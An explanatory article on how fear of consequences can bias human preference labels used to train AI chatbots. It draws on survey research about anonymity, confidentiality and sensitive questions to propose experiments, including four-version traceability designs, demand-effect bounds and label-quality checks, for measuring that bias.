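# Detecting and measuring fear-driven bias in feedback with anonymity, observation and logging experiments

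## How fear changes feedback and why it matters for AI training data

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people which of two answers is better and train later models on the replies. Some replies are wrong because people are afraid. Fear-driven bias is the part of the error in feedback that occurs because people expect harm if someone learns or misuses their true answer.

Suppose a contractor for an AI company is comparing two answers to a question about that company's safety record. One lists promises the company broke, and the other is polite and vague. The contractor thinks the critical answer is better, but she knows the annotation platform stores every choice under her name and the company decides whether to renew her contract, so she picks the polite one. The company now has a false record of her judgment that looks exactly like a true one. An employee rating answers about labour law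 on an office account could do the same, as could a citizen rating answers about a government that punishes its critics.

Most of the evidence on how fear affects honest answers comes from surveys and workplaces, since there are still no direct experiments on feedback to AI systems. The survey findings may or may not hold when someone clicks to choose between two chatbot responses.

### From a choice to a reward model

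A rater is anyone whose judgment of an AI output is recorded, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. A preference label records which of two outputs a rater said was better, and a preference dataset is a collection of these labels that developers use to train or evaluate a model. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screen on which ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two responses, and they presume that such choices are used in training.

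The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe its standard form in three stages. Annotators label the response they prefer in each pair. Developers then use these labels to train a reward model that scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The calculation uses only the contractor's label, not her private opinion.

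The link between labels and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, the rule that the log-odds of preferring one output to another equal the difference between their scores:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = r(A) − r(B)

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose A is a polite answer, B is a critical one, and honest raters would split evenly between them. Then P is 0.50 and the difference in scores is zero. Now suppose a fifth of the labels come from frightened raters, and fear raises their chance of choosing the polite answer by 15 percentage points. The overall share of polite choices rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, to 0.53, and log(0.53/0.47) is about 0.12. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score the polite answer 0.12 higher, even though the raters think the two answers are equally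 good.

The numbers are illustrative and come from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026). The paper covers psychological strain among raters and has no data on fear, but the arithmetic is the same whatever shifts the labels.

A gap of 0.12 on one pair is small. The trouble is that it has a direction. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, their slips go both ways and tend to cancel as labels accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a shift which keeps going the same way stays in the average, however many labels the developers collect. More data from the same frightened raters would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. (How much this changes the behaviour of a finished model is a separate question.)

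The usual quality checks would probably do little to detect fear-driven bias. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI selected annotators who often agreed with one another, but raters who all fear the same client will agree too. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person gives the same rating to the same content on different occasions. In one dataset, they found an annotator who had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. This check can catch people who are careless or have no opinion, but a contractor who picks the polite answer every time would pass it.

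Fear is also missing from the table of common preference-data errors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That table covers raters who favour long answers or confident wrong ones, conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, and standards that drift over time.

### Threats from outside and embarrassment

People give untrue answers for many reasons besides fear, such as misreading the question, getting tired or wanting to look good. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between extrinsic and intrinsic threats. A threat is extrinsic if certain responses carry the risk of sanctions, as with questions about illegal behaviour. It is intrinsic if the subject is very personal or stressful, or if an honest answer would damage the respondent's self-image. Fear-driven bias concerns extrinsic threats, such as dismissal, prosecution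 and exposure to people who may retaliate, and excludes embarrassment alone.

Survey researchers often use "social desirability bias" to cover both the wish to look good and the fear of consequences. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, object to that name because when respondents fear that their answers will reach a government, an armed group or an employer, the worry is "not what is socially desirable but instead what is safe". The two motives can also favour opposite answers. In an office where colleagues admire anyone who stands up to management, the wish to look good encourages critical answers, while the fear of losing one's job encourages polite ones. An experiment that measured only the combined effect could find no bias even though both motives were influencing answers.

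Blair and colleagues hold that this kind of bias occurs only if the respondent meets four conditions: she has a person or organisation in mind, believes they can work out her answer at least roughly, believes they prefer a particular answer, and expects harm to herself or others if she doesn't give it. The contractor meets all four conditions. She is thinking of the company, her name is on the label, she assumes the company likes praise, and she could lose her contract.

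An experimenter can most easily change the second belief, traceability, which is the degree to which a respondent believes that someone can link an answer back to them. Technical facts affect traceability only as far as raters know and trust them. Even a perfectly anonymous form won't reassure a rater who thinks the anonymity is a lie, and secret logging won't frighten raters unless they find out about it.

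The threat a rater faces also depends on which outputs are being compared. A pair of outputs is sensitive when choosing one of them could plausibly harm the rater if the choice became known. A neutral pair, such as two recipes for bread, carries no such risk. Subjects other than politics can be sensitive too. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives investment strategies, risk preferences and financial objectives as examples of what preference labels can reveal.

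All of this assumes that the rater has a true answer to hide. Blair and colleagues define the bias as the average reported answer minus the average true answer, and they add that the definition fails if people hold no particular attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF raters often have no such attitude and make up a judgment on the spot. This objection is serious for vague or unfamiliar comparisons, but it seems weaker for the contractor, who knows quite well which answer she thinks is better. An experiment can still compare the average choices of two groups of raters without knowing what each person privately thought. But if the raters had no settled view, a difference between the groups would show only that the conditions changed their choices, and it would be wrong to call one set of choices the true one.

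### False answers and missing answers

The contractor could also have skipped the comparison. Fear distorts feedback by both routes: people give a false answer, or they give none.

Suppose 50 of 100 raters prefer the critical answer and 50 prefer the polite one. If ten of the first group lie, the polite answer gets 60% of the labels. If the same ten skip the question, it gets 50 of 90 labels, or about 56%. The shift is smaller but in the same direction, and nobody can tell from the labels alone that anyone is missing, so an experiment has to count skips as well as choices. Missing answers may well be the bigger problem with ordinary users, who can close the window, whereas a paid annotator usually has to choose something.

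The survey evidence on this second route is mixed. According to *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* (2010), a lot of earlier research indicated that worries about confidentiality can substantially reduce survey participation. Yet in two laboratory studies it summarises, only virtual certainty of disclosure made people less willing to take part, and the risk had more effect when the topic was sensitive. The survey in those studies was hypothetical, so participants faced no real risk.

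The numbers on false answers are firmer, and they also come from surveys. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled six studies in which the researchers already knew the truth about each respondent. On average, reports of the sensitive behaviour or trait fell 42% short of the known value. The shortfall grew by about 12 percentage points for each step on a 0-to-4 scale of topic sensitivity. The 42% figure comes from only six studies with widely varying results, and it doesn't separate the effect of fear from that of embarrassment.

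Blair and colleagues compared direct survey questions with an indirect method across three decades of studies and found biases that were typically smaller than 10 percentage points. This seemingly much milder result is compatible with the earlier one because the two are shares of different things. The bias in a population estimate is the share of people who have something to hide multiplied by the share of them who hide it. If 10% of a population has committed some offence and 42% of the offenders deny it, the estimate is only 4.2 points too low.

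This matters for preference labels because the opinion that people hide may be common. If half of all raters prefer the critical answer, far more people could be frightened out of saying so. If they denied their preference at the same rate as people in the surveys, the error would be 21 points. There is no evidence that this rate carries over to preference labels, and it could be much lower for a quick click on a screen. Still, the small average effect in surveys is not a good reason to expect a small effect here.

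The amount of bias also depends on the topic. Blair and colleagues found almost no bias in survey questions about prejudice, but found that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes, with weaker evidence that they understate their criticism. The questions about regimes are the closest to the contractor's situation, because in both cases the threat comes from somebody with the power to punish.

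Chatbots, however, may frighten people less than interviewers do. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment in which 188 people took part in chatbot interviews on a sensitive topic, confirmed earlier reports that people tell chatbots more than they should. Disclosing information in conversation is different from choosing between two outputs, but the finding is still a reason to measure fear among chatbot users before assuming it exists.

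### Why changing the situation can reveal fear

Researchers who want to measure fear-driven bias usually have no record of what raters really think. They can work around this because misreporting on sensitive topics is largely situational, according to *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review of survey research by Tourangeau and Yan. The review found that such misreporting is quite common and depends on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed. Respondents edit their answers, more or less deliberately, to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) gives some weight to personality, such as a stable need for approval, but also counts the interviewer, the survey design and the setting among the causes.

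Misreporting depends on the situation, so a researcher can detect it by putting the same question to two randomly formed groups, making one group's situation safer, and comparing the answers. This method could not detect misreporting by people who do it in every situation. Three such comparisons are useful for feedback on AI systems.

One type of experiment compares identified responses with anonymous ones. A response is anonymous if nobody, including the collector, can link it to the person who gave it. Confidentiality is weaker because the collector can make the link but promises not to reveal it. Companies' feedback buttons tend to offer something closer to confidentiality. When a user of Claude clicks thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback. The user has to trust Anthropic to remove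 the link, and the conversation may still contain identifying details that the user typed.

Another comparison is between observed responses and self-administered ones, which respondents give alone, with no interviewer hearing or seeing the answer. It varies the administration mode, meaning how a question is asked and answered, for example with an interviewer, on paper or on a screen. For the contractor, the observed condition might be a supervisor sitting beside her as she chooses.

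Logged feedback, unlike unlogged feedback, is stored with an account, a conversation or another identifying record. ChatGPT's rating buttons are one example. OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that if they rate a response, the company may train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training. A user who has just asked about a dispute with her boss might hesitate to rate the answer.

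In each comparison, raters should judge neutral pairs, such as two bread recipes, as well as sensitive ones. Anonymity may make people careless, for instance, and carelessness would affect their judgments of neutral pairs too. Researchers also need a manipulation check, a question that tests whether participants noticed and believed what the experiment told them. Some raters will not believe any promise of safety. With them, researchers can use indirect questioning, a family of methods that estimate how common an answer is in a group without revealing any one person's answer.

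## Designing a comparison that isolates fear

Suppose a company randomly splits its contractors into two groups and asks everyone to compare the same answers about its safety record. One group uses named accounts, while the other uses a form that records no names. The named group picks the polite answer 60% of the time and the anonymous group 50% of the time. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the difference in conditions must have changed what people chose, but fear is only one possible reason.

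### The quantity to estimate

Take one rater and one pair of outputs. Let Y(1) equal 1 if she would choose the polite output while believing that someone could trace her choice, and 0 if she would choose the critical one. Let Y(0) be her choice between the same two outputs if she believed nobody could trace it. Statisticians call Y(1) and Y(0) potential outcomes, because only one of them can actually happen. The quantity to estimate is the average difference between them:

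effect of traceability = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E means the average over all raters in the study. The effect is the share who would choose the polite output if they all believed their choices were traceable, minus the share of the same raters who would choose it if they all believed their choices were untraceable. With shares of 0.60 and 0.50, the effect is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. This net figure could result from 10% of raters switching to the polite output, or from 15% switching to it while 5% switched away.

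Researchers cannot observe the same raters in both states of mind at once. Random assignment forms two groups that are alike on average, so each group shows roughly what everyone would have done in its condition. This no longer holds if researchers drop the raters who skipped a comparison, because fear may have affected who skipped. Treating a skip as a third outcome and reporting the share of each outcome among everyone in each group is safer.

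Researchers can decide what to tell raters about anonymity, but they can't make raters believe it. Suppose 90% of the named group and 40% of the anonymous group think the company can trace their choices. The message has then changed the beliefs of only about half the raters. If believing they can be traced would shift those raters' choices by 20 points, the two groups will differ by only about 10 points.

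### Other reasons the groups might differ

Random assignment shows that a condition caused a difference, but not which part of the condition caused it. Participants often guess what a researcher hopes to find and act on the guess, which psychologists and economists call a demand effect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) illustrates the problem with the dictator game, in which one participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. A player might naturally give $4 out of $10 whether or not the recipient knows that anyone is making a choice. But when the recipient knows, the player guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the recipient doesn't know, the player guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment would then find an effect of $5 when the true effect is zero. Randomising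 can't remove this error because each condition prompts a different guess.

Embarrassment is harder to separate from fear because a named account increases both. The contractor may choose the polite answer to avoid looking rude, even if nobody could punish her.

Anonymity may also make people careless, which can be mistaken for an effect of fear. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the polite answer, nobody is afraid, and a fifth of the anonymous group click at random between the two answers. The polite share in that group falls to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, so fear appears to have added 4 points to the named group's 70%. If 70% of raters had preferred the critical answer instead, the same carelessness would have hidden a 4-point effect of fear.

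If raters learn which version they will get before they agree to take part, frightened ones may decline the named version and accept the anonymous one, leaving more frightened people in the anonymous group. Researchers should therefore assign conditions after raters agree, and record who drops out. In the online experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, fewer than 2% of participants dropped out on average, at similar rates across groups given different instructions. Ordinary chatbot users would probably drop out more often.

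Raters may also react to what they think the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite earlier research in which annotators overrode their own judgment because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Someone who reads that the company stores her choices under her name may infer that it will train on them, while an anonymous form may look like an opinion poll. Both groups should read the same statement about training. They should also answer exactly the same question, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording the question alone could change people's preferences in some settings. (Their participants compared sequences of moves by a vehicle in a simple game, not chatbot answers.)

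| Cause of the difference | What researchers would expect to see | What separates it from fear |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment | The effect remains when the viewer can't punish anyone | The same viewer, with and without power over the rater |
| Wish to please the researcher | Choices follow hints about the expected result | Neutral wording, and deliberate hints in both directions |
| Carelessness | Neutral pairs change too, and raters contradict themselves more | Neutral pairs, repeated pairs and pairs with a known better answer |
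| Different people answering | Unequal refusals, skips and departures | Assignment after agreement, with everyone kept in the count |
| Beliefs about training | Choices depend on what raters think the labels are for | The same statement about training in both groups |

### Building the experiment

To check whether a named account makes people gentler about everything, researchers need neutral pairs that resemble the sensitive ones, not just pairs such as two bread recipes, which are good for catching carelessness. If a sensitive pair sets a critical answer about the company beside a polite one, a neutral pair could do the same for a kettle maker that closed decades ago, with answers of matching length and tone. If the named group also becomes more likely to choose the polite answer about the kettle maker, something other than fear of the company is affecting its choices.

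A pilot study under the safest available conditions can show which pairs are useful. If 90% of raters already prefer the polite answer, at most 10% can switch to it, so even severe fear will have little measurable effect. Pairs leave more room for an effect when raters disagree or mostly prefer the critical answer.

The researchers then randomly assign whether each rater's choices can be traced. One group reads that the company will store each choice with the rater's name, and the other reads that nobody, including the research team, can link a choice to a person. Both statements have to be true. Lying would be unfair to people who rely on the promise, and raters who learn that researchers lie will stop believing later promises.

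A second factor varies what the company can do with the choices. Half of each group reads only the company's ordinary terms. The other half also reads a binding commitment that the company won't use these choices in decisions about pay or renewal. None of the four resulting versions contains a threat. The least protected raters work under their usual conditions, which is easier to defend ethically than inventing a danger.

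The commitment should narrow the gap between the named and anonymous groups if fear causes it, but not if embarrassment does. Suppose that under the ordinary terms 62% of the named group and 50% of the anonymous group choose the polite answer, a gap of 12 points. With the commitment, the shares are 54% and 50%, a gap of 4. The company sees the named group's names and choices in both cases, so the embarrassment of being seen should be about the same. The 8-point reduction therefore comes from raters worrying less about what the company might do. The remaining 4 points could be embarrassment, but they could also come from raters who don't trust the commitment, so 8 is probably a cautious estimate of the effect of fear.

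Researchers could instead vary who sees the choices, for example the company or a university with no power over the rater. This is easier to arrange but harder to interpret, because changing the audience may change how the rater wants to appear as well as the threat she faces. She may want to seem loyal to the company but clever to a professor.

Survey research gives some support for describing the consequences explicitly. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, researchers asked volunteers to read imaginary survey invitations and rate their willingness to take part from 0 to 10. The invitations varied the topic and the stated chance that someone would connect respondents' names with their answers. In an earlier experiment that mentioned no harm, this chance affected willingness only in the analysis of all eight invitations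 each person saw, presumably because people could compare them. Once the invitations also described a harm, the chance affected willingness even for the first invitation people read. The experiments measured willingness to take part, so the results are not direct evidence about false answers or preference labels.

A feedback experiment should not let harm increase with the sensitivity of the topic, as it did in that study. A leak from the survey on sex might end a relationship, while a leak from the survey on work might bring junk mail, so the reader can't tell how much people were reacting to the topic and how much to the harm. In the four-version design, raters judge the same sensitive pairs with and without the commitment, so the consequences change but the topic doesn't.

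The manipulation check comes after the last comparison. One question tests what raters noticed, such as "What did the instructions say would happen to your choices?" Another tests what they believed, such as "How likely is it that someone at the company could find out what you chose?" A third measures perceived risk by asking how likely they would be to suffer harm if that happened, and how serious the harm would be. Some raters will think exposure is certain but harmless, and others will think it is unlikely but ruinous. A single question about "concern" would not distinguish between these two groups.

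Asking these questions first could create the worry that researchers want to measure. In the experiment with imaginary invitations, a few opening questions about privacy lowered willingness to take part by about 0.4 points on the 11-point scale. Even if the questions come last, a contractor who is afraid of the company may not admit it on the company's platform, so little reported fear in the named group is weak evidence that nobody was afraid.

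The main result should include all raters, whether or not they passed the check. The same survey study kept only the 72% of respondents who noticed differences between the invitations, although adding the others back changed little. Exclusion could matter more in a fear experiment because people may remember an unsettling message better than a reassuring one. Dropping those who fail the check could then remove different kinds of people from each group and undo the random assignment.

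### Where fear should have the largest effect

Nobody has a reason to punish a choice between two bread recipes, so it doesn't meet Blair and colleagues' conditions for bias, and traceability shouldn't affect it. If fear biases answers, traceability should therefore have a larger effect on sensitive pairs than on neutral ones. A difference in how people answer the two kinds of pair would not be enough to show fear.

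The survey on willingness to take part shows why. Sensitive topics lowered willingness by about 2.7 points even when the invitation mentioned no risk, perhaps because people dislike such surveys. The risk itself had a smaller effect. The published coefficients imply that raising the chance of exposure from one in a million to one in ten lowered willingness by about 1.2 points for sensitive topics and 0.5 points for the others. The prediction concerns the 0.7-point difference between these two drops. The evidence for this difference is moderate. The overall test fell just short of the usual standard for the first invitation (p = 0.071) but was clear across all eight (p = 0.001).

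Misreporting in surveys is also consistent with a fear of punishment. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 percentage points, while the averages for questions about sexual orientation are below 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. But the topics and countries differ in many other ways, so the contrast can't establish the cause.

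If fear causes the bias, the effect should also be larger among people with more to lose, so a contractor with one client should react more strongly than a contractor with ten. But researchers can't randomly assign how much a contractor depends on a client, and contractors with one client may also be newer to the work and less sure of their judgment. A larger effect among them would therefore support the fear explanation but not prove it.

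Ideally, information about dependence predates the experiment. *Where to place sensitive questions*, a study of prejudice measures in survey experiments, suggests that asking before treatment may be best because it preserves randomisation. But a question about money worries just before the comparisons might alarm the contractor, and using her personnel record would break the promise of anonymity. One solution is to sort raters beforehand into a few large groups, such as those with one client and those with several, and randomise within each group. Giving each group its own version of the form identifies the group an answer came from, but not the person.

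Raters may also fear different people. Some may fear a company that likes praise, while others may fear colleagues who are in a labour dispute with the company and would resent any praise for it. If one group moves 10 points towards the polite answer and an equally large group moves 10 points away, the average effect is zero. Researchers should record which output each group would consider safe before the experiment, because afterwards it is too easy to find a subgroup that fits the hypothesis.

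### One condition per rater, or both

In a between-person design, each rater sees one condition, while in a within-person design, each rater works under both, perhaps named on Monday and anonymous on Tuesday. The within-person design needs fewer raters because stable differences between people cancel out. It can also show who changed their answers.

Testing the same person under both conditions has serious drawbacks for measuring fear, though. The contractor who chose the polite answer on Monday may repeat it on Tuesday to be consistent, and this carry-over would hide the effect. She may also wonder why the company has stopped asking for her name. If she suspects a trap, she will be as careful as before. If she works out the purpose of the study, she may exaggerate the difference to be helpful.

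The researcher also has to link a person's choices in the two conditions to compare them, so the supposedly anonymous condition is only confidential. Even if the link is just a random code, the contractor must trust that nobody can connect the code with her named account from Monday.

The experiment with imaginary invitations suggests that contrast alone can change results. The researchers treated the first invitation as the more rigorous test because respondents had nothing to compare it with. A feedback experiment can likewise give each rater only one level of traceability and one statement about consequences, while showing everyone both sensitive and neutral pairs. If it's impossible to recruit enough people, each rater can see both conditions in random order, several days apart. The results from each person's first condition can then be reported separately, since they are free of carry-over.

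### When a promise of anonymity gives a hint

Telling raters "Your answers are anonymous, so please be completely honest" suggests that honesty will be unpleasant for someone. A rater comparing a polite answer with a critical one can then easily guess which one the researcher wants them to choose. Even a bare promise of anonymity may give the same hint. De Quidt and colleagues mention that the economist George Loewenstein raised a similar suspicion about a well-known dictator-game experiment. He suspected that participants who received more anonymity may have responded to what the experimenter seemed to want.

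Neutral wording helps, but researchers can't be sure that it has removed every hint. De Quidt and colleagues propose adding hints deliberately, in both directions, and measuring how far behaviour moves. In the mild version, participants read that the researchers expect people given these instructions to do more, or less, of something than they normally would. The strong version begins "You will do us a favor if you" and then names the action.

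In the contractor experiment, some raters in each condition would read that the research team expects more polite choices than usual, and others that it expects fewer. Suppose the polite shares after the first and second hints are 62% and 58% in the named group, and 52% and 48% in the anonymous group. The smallest effect consistent with these figures is 58 − 52 = 6 percentage points, and the largest is 62 − 48 = 14. Demand alone could not explain the whole difference between named and anonymous raters, though it could have if the range had included zero.

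These bounds assume that people generally go along with a hint instead of defying it, and that the deliberate hint is at least as strong as any already in the design. De Quidt and colleagues found good support for the first assumption. The second cannot be tested directly, so they compared the effects of their hints with the results of five dictator-game studies, four of which varied anonymity and one the presence of a white foreigner in Sierra Leone. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average, while the mild hints produced a 17% difference and the strong ones 42%. The comparison is rough, because anonymity may have changed giving for reasons unrelated to pleasing the experimenter.

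Across 11 tasks and about 19,000 participants, the mild hints moved behaviour by an average of 0.13 standard deviations and the strong hints by 0.6. In most tasks, the effect of the mild hints was not statistically significant. De Quidt and colleagues recommend the mild version for most studies. For a fear experiment, the strong version seems safer, at least for a subset of raters, because promising anonymity before a question about someone's employer is an unusually clear signal. The 11 tasks covered economic games, investment choices and simple effort, and none measured fear or preference labels.

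It also matters who gives the hints. If the company runs the experiment and writes that "we expect more polite choices", it tells the contractor what her client wants to hear. That could increase her fear, so her reaction would reflect more than a wish to please a researcher. De Quidt and colleagues acknowledge that when the experimenter stands in for a real authority, the response to the experimenter's wishes may be part of what the study should measure. An outside research team can avoid much of this confusion by making clear that the expectation is its own and that the company had no part in it.

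### Checking the quality of the labels

Raters contradict themselves even when nobody threatens them. Ghafouri and colleagues studied two public datasets: PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. About 20% of the pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

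In PluriHarms, filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how widely an annotator's scores varied within one theme with how widely they varied across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully distinguished mild requests from severe ones on the same theme could therefore look inconsistent. In the researchers' simulations with panels of five, keeping only the less consistent annotators also flipped some judgments. So the choice of annotators matters, but the excluded annotators weren't necessarily wrong.

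Ghafouri and colleagues did not test fear. They didn't vary who could trace the ratings, and a footnote describes the annotation judgments as anonymous and minimal-risk. Their result is still a warning for fear experiments. If anonymity makes some raters careless, discarding inconsistent raters will remove more people from the anonymous group than from the named one, which could create a false difference between the groups or hide a real one. It is better to keep everyone in the main analysis and compare the groups' contradiction rates.

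Repeated pairs make that comparison possible. For routine annotation, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual. At those rates, each rater would have to complete roughly 200 to 400 items, which is too many for a short experiment. A few repeats per person are enough to compare large groups, though too few to judge any one rater.

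The repeats can also show the two answers in reverse order. A rater who always clicks the answer on the left will then contradict herself every time. When a pair first appears, the polite answer should be on the left for half of the raters in each condition, so that a habit of clicking left isn't mistaken for a preference for politeness.

Pairs with a known better answer reveal raters who aren't reading at all. For example, one output might answer a question about boiling an egg while the other discusses train timetables. These pairs have to be neutral, since a frightened rater could read a sensitive pair carefully and still choose the worse answer. If the anonymous group fails more of these checks, carelessness probably explains part of any difference between the groups. If both groups do equally well on the checks and on the repeated neutral pairs, carelessness is a much weaker explanation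 for a difference on the sensitive pairs.

Asking people to confirm or explain their choices is a poor substitute for a comparison. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. In some trials, Wu secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Written explanations would also make a fear experiment less safe for participants, because a contractor's writing style could identify her even on an anonymous form.

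## Comparing identified with anonymous responses

A company that wants to compare named raters with anonymous ones has to decide how identifiable each group will be. Real feedback systems use several arrangements between a signed form and an unsigned one, and some may worry raters much more than others.

### Degrees of traceability

| Arrangement | What the collector can do | What the respondent has to trust |
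|---|---|---|
| Name on the answer | See who gave it | That nobody will use it against her |
| Persistent account | Connect everything from one account, and often find its owner through payment or login records | That nobody will look up the owner |
| Numeric code | Find the person, if a list matching codes to people exists | That there is no such list, or that it is safe |
| Promised confidentiality | Make the link, but not reveal it without breaking a promise | The promise, and everyone who handles the data |
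| No link at all | Nothing, unless the answers themselves identify her | That there really is no link |

These arrangements overlap, because a collector can promise confidentiality for answers linked to a name, an account or a code. An experiment should therefore not remove the name from a form and add a paragraph about privacy at the same time.

Raters may also rank the arrangements differently from the table. For example, a contractor who is always logged in may hardly think about her account, but an unexplained number at the bottom of the page could alarm her.

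### Paying and reminding people without linking their answers

With a truly anonymous form, researchers don't know who has answered, which makes it hard to pay people who take part and remind those who haven't.

Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) tried several ways around this in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*. They posted a 25-page questionnaire to 324 men who had served in the US forces around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War and had applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) disability benefits. The questions covered combat, sexual assault, childhood abuse, mental health and sexual orientation.

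The researchers randomly assigned each man to one of three conditions. In the confidential condition, the front page of the questionnaire had a visible code that identified him. In the envelope condition, only the return envelope had a number, and staff separated the questionnaire from the envelope as soon as they opened it. In the postcard condition, neither the questionnaire nor the envelope had an identifying number, and the man sent back a separate numbered postcard to show that he had replied.

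The postcard offers the strongest protection, but people may return only the card or only the questionnaire. Some may send two questionnaires without anyone noticing. The numbered envelope avoids these problems, but the respondent has to trust whoever opens it.

Payment was simpler because everyone received $10 or $20 in cash with the first mailing, so nobody had to check who had earned it. The larger sum raised the response rate from 52.8% to 68.1%. It also attracted younger men. Among the men who replied, 35% of those sent $20 were 50 or older, compared with 57% of those sent $10. An experiment on fear should therefore pay its named and anonymous groups the same amount, or the payment could account for some of the difference between them.

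Murdoch and colleagues also wanted to compare the men who replied with those who didn't. They put a few administrative facts into a short code on a sticker. For example, "504ADBY" meant a man aged 50 or over who had served four years in the Army and received VA benefits. Hundreds of thousands of veterans could fit that description, but in a team of 12 contractors, a code for age, language and length of service might fit only one person.

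The researchers disguised the sticker as part of a return address. Such a disguise would be a bad idea in an experiment on fear, because the experiment depends on raters believing what they are told. Researchers can use the same method openly by telling raters which facts are on the form and how many people those facts apply to.

Contractors who work online could take part in much the same way. The company would pay a flat fee in advance to everyone it invites, and an outside team would host the comparisons. After finishing, each contractor would confirm on a separate page, under her name, that she had taken part, so that reminders went only to people who hadn't. But if an unnamed set of choices arrives at 14:02 and a named confirmation at 14:03, anyone who holds both logs can match them. The outside team should avoid storing exact times or network addresses with the choices, and could ask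 contractors to confirm a day or two later.

### Who responds when answers are traceable

*Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias* (Perneger, Cullati and colleagues, 2014) reports an unplanned comparison. The researchers were surveying doctors and nurses at the University Hospitals of Geneva about regrets over patient care, which can involve medical errors, and had numbered the return envelopes to keep track of reminders. An unusually large share of the first replies came from people who had ticked a box to decline to take part. The researchers suspected that the numbers were the cause, so they sent the survey with unnumbered envelopes to 500 more people from the same randomly ordered staff lists.

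Among eligible staff, 30.3% of the numbered group and 35.0% of the unnumbered group completed the questionnaire, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). There was stronger evidence of a difference in open refusals, which made up 23.1% of the numbered group and 17.5% of the unnumbered group (p = 0.016). The share who never replied was almost the same in both groups. But the unnumbered envelopes went out two months after the others, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results.

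Perneger and colleagues then combined their result with six earlier experiments on health surveys. Across all seven, making responses identifiable lowered participation by 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.4.

Other experiments found no clear effect on participation. Bader, Bauer and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Concerns in Responses to Sensitive Questions*, delivered 3,725 questionnaires to randomly selected households in Munich. Half of the questionnaires had a number at the foot of each page, which scanning software needed to recognise the form. Half of these also came with a letter explaining that the number was the same on every copy and could not identify anyone. The response rates were 31.0% without the number, 30.2% with the number alone, and 30.1% with the number and the explanation.

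In Murdoch and colleagues' trial, 56.0% of the confidential group replied, compared with 63.3% of the envelope group and 62.3% of the postcard group. With only about 108 men in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.49). The review *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* pooled two trials with 2,070 participants and found no evidence that anonymity affected response rates, but its estimate was very uncertain. If half of people would answer an identifiable survey, the confidence interval allows for about 40% to 58% answering an anonymous one, so the review doesn't contradict the 2.4-point effect.

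A loss of two or three points is probably harmless in most surveys, but for preference labels the effect would depend on who was missing. Suppose 35% of users would rate a pair of answers anonymously, half preferring the critical answer and half the polite one. If traceability lowers participation by 2.4 points, and all the users lost prefer the critical answer, the critical share of the remaining labels falls from 50% to about 46%. None of these experiments involved ratings of AI outputs, so the example only shows how much a small loss could matter.

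### How traceability changes the answers

In Munich, the number on the form did seem to affect people's answers. The questionnaire contained 38 items about attitudes towards groups such as immigrants, homeless people and people with disabilities. Respondents with numbered forms expressed less hostility, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations without the explanation and 0.13 with it. On less sensitive questions, such as those about life satisfaction and the neighbourhood, the average differences were below 0.01. People with numbered forms also skipped more of the sensitive items, about 1.5% compared with 0.9%.

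This experiment is useful because nobody's answers were traceable in any of the groups. The number's effect must therefore have come from what people believed about it or felt when they saw it. The less sensitive questions also served as neutral pairs, and they make general carelessness an unlikely explanation.

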